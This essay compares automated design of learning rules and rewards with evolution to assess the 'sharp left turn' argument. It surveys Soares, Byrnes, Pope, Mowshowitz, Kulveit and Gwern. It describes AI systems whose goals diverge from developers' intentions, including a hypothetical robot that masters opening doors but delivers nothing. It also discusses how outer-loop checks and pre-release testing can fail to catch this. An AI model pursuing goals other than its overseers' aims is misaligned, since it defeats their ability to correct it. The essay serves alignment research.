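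Each generation's words influence the next one's genes only by affecting who survives and has children, so over 100,000 years, or some 4,000 generations, the human genome will have absorbed very little of what people said. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children speaking 20,000 words a day would produce about 730 billion words in that time. He suggests that evolution had this much data with which to shape the human capacity for language, but a lineage doesn't train on its words as a language model does.

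## Does automated rule design repeat evolution's two-level structure?

Some forecasts of dangerous AI rest partly on an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection produced brains that learn, and soon, by evolutionary standards, people used them to build aircraft and contraceptives. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects something similar from AI. He thinks a system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, while the training that kept its behaviour acceptable won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

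Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, so a system that learns enough of them becomes capable in almost every field, but that nothing comparable pulls it towards the goals its developers want. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the gene copies that individuals and their relatives pass on, yet people mostly want things like good food and sex. They kept wanting these after they understood how reproduction works, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

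How much we can learn about AI from this history depends on which process we compare to evolution. People usually compare it to gradient descent, which builds a trained network. Automated rule design looks like a closer match because its outer loop builds a learner.

### Byrnes's case for human design

Steven Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) argues that people will write the decisive learning algorithm themselves. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can learn to do whatever people can. Byrnes says the evolutionary analogy holds only if an automated outer process finds an inner algorithm, does most of the real design work, and is no longer needed once the inner algorithm runs. He prefers to compare the source code for a training run to the genome, training to learning within a lifetime, and engineers to evolution.

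One of his reasons is that automated search suits algorithms that run quickly but are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run, and they are simple enough for people to write because they rest on a few general principles.

He also doubts that the outer loop would get enough information. If testing each candidate means training a learner from scratch to general intelligence, each test will take at least weeks or months. In a reasonable time the outer loop would receive perhaps dozens of bits, which is enough to tune some settings but not to invent an algorithm.

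His last argument is that a search over neural networks might build a sorting routine or a memory store out of matrix multiplications, which would run much more slowly than ordinary code for the same job.

Byrnes does expect developers to use outer loops to tune learning rates and network designs. He also allows that a few more such searches might be enough to reach AGI, though he doubts it.

Commenters on his essay raise several objections. One cites AutoML-Zero and the search that Co-Reyes and Miao describe, which rediscovered temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replies that the loss function in that search held at most 104 bits. This allows about $2 \times 10^{31}$ different losses, but thousands of lines of human code surround the loss. The researchers had also made sure that their search language could express temporal-difference learning.

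Another commenter thinks the speed penalty would be far below a factor of ten, because developers can choose a network design that suits their chips. A third expects training to shape, through meta-learning, how networks change their own weights. Byrnes answers that they may disagree mainly about words, since he wouldn't call a process evolution-like if people had designed most of the algorithm and understood why it learns.

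### How far DiscoRL counts against Byrnes

In 2021, Byrnes thought it telling that attempts to learn a learning algorithm from scratch, if there were any, had not produced state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL has since done so, at least in its developers' tests. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives Disco57 an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, better than earlier hand-designed rules. (The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results.)

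DiscoRL's rule is also much harder to understand than an evolved loss. Its roughly 750,000 meta-parameters take up about 24 million bits at 32 bits each, over 200,000 times the limit Byrnes gave for the loss. That figure is only an upper bound on the rule's information, because many different settings would produce nearly the same rule. Still, a programmer can explain DQNReg in a sentence, while Luo had to erase, freeze and transplant the memory of DiscoRL's rule to find out what it does.

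In his argument about information, Byrnes assumed that the outer loop gets a single score at the end of each lifetime. DiscoRL's meta-gradients are available before a lifetime ends and provide far more than one number. The search also doesn't have to train the most capable learner each time if a rule found with small agents works for larger ones, as the DiscoRL team reports.

Both ways around the argument have drawbacks. Short windows introduce short-horizon bias, and transfer can fail at larger scales, as VeLO's did. If a learner needed years of experience before its important abilities appeared, a short window might miss them, and Byrnes's argument would apply again.

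DiscoRL shows that a search can do most of the design of one central part of a learning algorithm. People still designed the agent's network, the optimizer and the value estimate, so DiscoRL falls well short of the process Byrnes argued against. Oh and colleagues suggest only that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in the future. Byrnes's prediction about practice has held up so far, since the best-documented large models are still trained with hand-written rules. But his doubt that an outer loop could supply an opaque learning rule now looks too strong.

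### Pope's explanation of the human case

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) calls human evolution a bad analogy for AI training. He explains the sudden rise in human abilities by how much learning evolution had previously discarded.

If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Human culture saves some of it. Pope supposes that one part in 10,000 survives:

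$$\frac{1.2 \text{ billion updates}}{10{,}000} = 120{,}000$$

Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. This assumes that one brain update gains at least as much as one generation of selection, and Pope thinks it probably gains more. In his account, brains improved smoothly, and progress jumped when people could build on what earlier generations had learned.

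AI developers have much less wasted learning to recover. They usually train a new model from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used only about 11% of the newest one's computation, so even perfect reuse would bring only a modest gain.

To repeat the human case by the same mechanism, Pope argues, a developer would have to do three things:

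1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose loss doesn't mention human values or objectives.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

Readers took the "inner optimizer" to mean human intelligence, but Pope later clarified that he meant the brain's update rule, which changes connections to reduce prediction errors and gain reward. This rule doesn't use genetic fitness, because an animal cannot count its descendants in time to learn from the result.

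Pope also considers it implausible that developers would put several orders of magnitude more resources into an inner loop than an outer one, because this would be inefficient. VeLO's training had already come close to this in 2022, but it spread its inner steps over many small networks. Even its longest lifetimes had 6,000 times fewer updates than Pope estimates for one person.

Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress in AI. It could come from AI systems that do AI research, or from systems that collect their own training data. He expects both to be less abrupt than the growth of human capabilities was, and to leave more room for experiments.

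### Replies about supervision, evidence and culture

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that an inner optimizer can be dangerous under much weaker conditions than Pope sets. An inner optimizer has the same effects whether or not anyone created it deliberately. It needs to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, but not billions of times more powerful. Supervision can also fail because it is too weak. Natural selection still acts on human culture, for instance by limiting the size of communities that have no children, but this has not kept culture aligned with reproduction.

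Pope answered that his list describes what would repeat the human mechanism, not every way AI could go wrong. This is a fair reply, but it narrows his claim, because an AI system could still come to act against its developers' aims in a way that has no parallel in human history.

They also disagree about whether human history is evidence at all. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that optimization processes generally produce sharp left turns, and let $H$ be the one that people went through. Bayes' rule gives

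$$\frac{P(G \mid H)}{P(\text{not } G \mid H)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(H \mid G)}{P(H \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks that evolution's special circumstances made the human case almost certain whether or not there is a general tendency. Both probabilities in the last fraction are then close to 1, so $H$ changes nothing. Mowshowitz argues that if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness, people would surely worry less about AI, so the actual history must increase the worry.

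Who is right depends on how well culture explains the human case. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability for $G$ and sets $P(H \mid G)$ to 1. Observing $H$ raises the probability of $G$ to only 24% if $P(H \mid \text{not } G)$ is 0.8, but to 56% if it is 0.2.

Jan Kulveit's objection applies directly to that number. Many animals already pass on some of what they learn through imitation and parental teaching, and beavers leave dams to their young. Kulveit finds it surprising that evolution would have left such a large gain unused when there were so many ways around the genetic bottleneck. He suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas vary and spread. In his toy example, a 128-bit spell gives anyone who repeats it a 50% fitness advantage. Even if our ancestors could easily have passed on a spell of that length, they might have waited a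 very long time for someone to find it.

If Kulveit is right, nobody understands the human case well enough to set $P(H \mid \text{not } G)$ close to 1. This doesn't establish that AI will make a similar jump, and Kulveit is also sceptical of other strong conclusions drawn from human evolution. On his view, the human case is some evidence, but of unknown strength, so comparing the mechanisms directly is more useful.

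One comment under Pope's essay argues that the AI industry as a whole may already meet his three conditions. Companies start many training runs with losses that don't include human values. The outer process is competition, in which other developers copy and fund the methods that do best on benchmarks. This process has far less optimization power than the training runs. Some developers also test thoroughly for safety only after a run is finished.

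Pope replied that no developer will suddenly have five to nine orders of magnitude more computing power than its predecessors. The commenter had not claimed this, and had suggested better algorithms as a likelier cause of a jump. But Pope's explanation of the human case does count against the comparison, because companies already pass on what they learn through papers, data and trained models. The comparison works better for goals, because competition rewards whatever impresses customers and investors, which may differ from what anyone would want an AI system to pursue.

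### The five features compared

The table compares the five features of evolution with ordinary training and three kinds of automated rule design. For ordinary training, gradient descent is the outer process and a "lifetime" is one use of the trained network, such as a conversation. RLDiscover is the example for code search.

| Feature of evolution | Ordinary training | VeLO | DiscoRL | Code search by language models |
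|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores machinery, not what was learned with it | no | yes | yes | mostly |
| Each lifetime starts afresh | partly | yes | yes, but the rule changes midway | yes |
| Far more learning inside lifetimes | no | yes | yes, by a smaller margin | yes |
| Outer score differs from what the learner pursues | unclear | no | mostly no | sometimes |
| Blind variation and selection | no | mostly | no | no |

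Gradient descent stores facts and skills in the same weights as any ability to learn from a prompt. VeLO and DiscoRL keep only the rule's meta-parameters, so what each trained network learned is discarded with the network. Code search keeps a program, which can contain knowledge about the task. For example, RLDiscover's winning programs for robot arms calculate the distance between the gripper and the object, which is closer to an instinct than to a general ability to learn.

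A language model begins each conversation with an empty working memory but keeps what is stored in its weights. By contrast, VeLO, DiscoRL and RLDiscover start each new network from scratch, although DiscoRL's rule changes during the network's lifetime, as if an animal's genes improved as it grew up.

Developers can choose whether each agent starts from scratch, as ELO's saved networks show. They can copy a trained agent exactly, whereas an animal can't copy what its brain has learned into its young. Pope's explanation of the human case depends on this limit, so automated rule design would repeat that case only if agents accumulated valuable learning and developers kept deleting it. The agents deleted in searches so far mostly classified small images or played video games, so they had little to pass on.

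**Learning inside lifetimes.** VeLO is the clearest match to evolution because its outer loop updates the optimizer only after complete training runs. RLDiscover trains an agent for at least 50,000 steps before scoring a program. DiscoRL changes its rule during agents' lifetimes, but each change uses updates from a large population of agents, so the agents' updates still greatly outnumber changes to the rule.

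In ordinary training, most of the learning happens in gradient descent. Models that reason at length before answering do more computation each time they are used, and one participant in the debate asked whether this restores the analogy with evolution. Another replied that developers can train on the content of the reasoning, whereas evolution cannot encode an animal's observations in its genes. These models also start each problem with everything they learned in training.

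Variation is less blind in automated rule design than in evolution. VeLO's outer loop tries random changes but combines their scores to estimate a gradient. DiscoRL's meta-gradient shows which way to change the rule, and a language model proposes edits based on its training data. But this guidance is only towards a better outer score. A meta-gradient points towards higher reward on the training games and contains no information about what agents will do elsewhere.

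### Whether the two loops share an objective

The fourth feature matters most for the claim about goals. VeLO's two loops both use the training loss and differ only in timing.

DiscoRL is less simple because the meta-network's targets could in principle push agents towards something other than reward. During discovery, the outer loop corrects such a push if it lowers reward within the window that the meta-gradient covers. After discovery, nothing corrects the rule, but it still receives reward from the agent's environment as input.

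A person's brain receives no signal of how eating sugar affects their number of descendants, so sugar still tastes rewarding in a city full of sweet shops. A DiscoRL agent in an unfamiliar game, by contrast, receives that game's actual score. If the rule handles the score badly, the agent will probably learn poorly. Most of the failures in Luo's tests look like this.

Both loops will optimize the game's score even if it is a poor measure of what people want. Hand-written rules have the same problem.

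Code search can already separate the two objectives. RLDiscover scores a program by its agents' return on the original task, but the program may also reward them for visiting unfamiliar states or making progress. The agents then learn from a reward that the search has partly designed, much as animals learn from innate rewards.

### What would change if the search also chose rewards

Pope describes a set-up that would resemble evolution much more closely. An outer loop trains fresh models with a reward function $F$, scores the results on a separate criterion $C$, and adjusts $F$ so that the next models score higher on $C$. Singh and colleagues did this on a small scale when they searched for the rewards that made simulated animals fittest. Whether the models' goals carry over to new environments depends on whether $F$ rewards success on $C$ itself or only things that usually go with it.

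In a hypothetical example, engineers run an automated search for rewards that help robots learn to deliver parcels. In all the training buildings, parcels wait behind green doors. A reward for opening green doors comes much sooner than a reward for a completed delivery, so robots learn faster with it and deliver more, and the search keeps it. Later, someone uses the same reward to train new robots in a building where the green doors lead to empty offices. These robots will become very good at opening green doors but will deliver nothing, and a better learning rule would only make them better at opening doors. Unlike robots trained with a rule that fails to learn, they are competent but have the wrong goal.

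Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a real search of this kind. In 2018, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture-the-flag. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. An outer process selected agents for winning matches and adjusted those internal rewards. It replaced weak agents with mutated copies of better ones, and unlike newborn animals, the copies kept what the originals had learned.

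The researchers used internal rewards because a win or loss provides at most one bit of information about thousands of actions, while points during the game provide feedback throughout. The same difficulty arises in evolution, since an animal's number of descendants provides little information about its individual actions. Pope notes that AI developers can often avoid this problem by training directly on the criterion they care about. That works if they can measure the criterion quickly. If the aim is a company's profit in five years or the safety of a drug, developers would have good engineering reasons to search for faster substitute rewards, and the fourth feature could return.

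### The outer loop as a slow check

Gwern sees two-level systems as a useful division of labour. The inner process learns quickly but may pursue the wrong thing, while the outer process is slow and wasteful but selects on results that are hard to fake. A company, for example, can plan with any internal measures it likes, but if those measures are badly wrong, it eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy provides only one bit of feedback on billions of decisions, but it still removes companies that rely on bad measures. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the outer process could likewise drop an internal reward that led agents to collect points but lose matches.

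This view explains why a separate inner objective can help, but the outer loop checks that objective only while the loop is running. Once developers freeze a rule or reward function and use it somewhere new, no further selection takes place unless they arrange it. The check also comes after the failure, which is acceptable for a lost match but not for an irreversible accident. The outer score must also cover enough time. VeLO's full-lifetime score is close to the slow but reliable evaluation Gwern describes, while DiscoRL's meta-gradient is faster but somewhat less reliable because it covers only a few updates.

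Gwern also points out that selection needs accurate copying to build up improvements. Companies vary and fail, but they can't clone themselves, so the best ones don't take over every industry. A computer can copy a learning rule perfectly, so automated rule design could accumulate improvements much better than competition between companies does. It could also spread a hidden flaw just as efficiently.

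Unlike evolution, developers can stop a run, inspect an agent halfway through its training, put useful weights into the next agent, and change the outer objective if they dislike the results. These are large advantages, but they depend on someone noticing a problem. An opaque rule makes inspection harder, and reusing weights passes on unwanted behaviors along with skills.

### What follows for risk

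Byrnes returned to the subject with a thought experiment in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). A designer called Ev builds humans by hand 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She writes their learning algorithm, chooses sensible innate rewards for things like sweet food, and tests everything in the Africa of that time. She then leaves, and when she comes back in 2025 she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control.

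Ev used no outer loop except some testing and tuning. She understood the learning algorithm and chose the rewards herself, but people's behaviour still surprised her because they had used what they learned to create options that didn't exist in her tests. If the thought experiment is sound, goals can diverge from a designer's intentions without a two-level search, so hand-written rules such as GRPO don't remove this risk.

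Byrnes accepts that developers have tools Ev lacked. He doubts that tests before release can give high confidence in a system that keeps learning, because it will later have ideas and options that didn't exist during the tests. Close supervision while the system runs would make a bigger difference, since Ev was away for 100,000 years, but people would have to keep up with what the system is learning.

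Automated rule design could still add to the risk. If a search chose the rewards as well as the rule, people might not know what goals an agent was learning or how it learned. If the search also discarded a great deal of valuable learning after each lifetime, later keeping that learning could suddenly make agents more capable, though the gain would be limited to what was being discarded. None of the systems in the table combines these conditions at a scale where this would matter.

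The two-level structure alone doesn't determine how capable the inner learner becomes, what it pursues or whether anyone monitors it. VeLO matches evolution on more features than DiscoRL does, but it produces only an optimizer that lowers the loss it is given. A search for rewards that ran on powerful agents would deserve more concern, even if it resembled evolution less because it used meta-gradients and reused every agent's weights.

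Existing transfer tests would be a poor guide to such a search. They measure agents' scores in unfamiliar environments, and a low score could mean that an agent has learned little or that it is skilfully pursuing something else. To tell which, researchers would have to train new agents with the finished reward function in environments where the reward and the outer criterion disagree, then examine what the agents have become good at.
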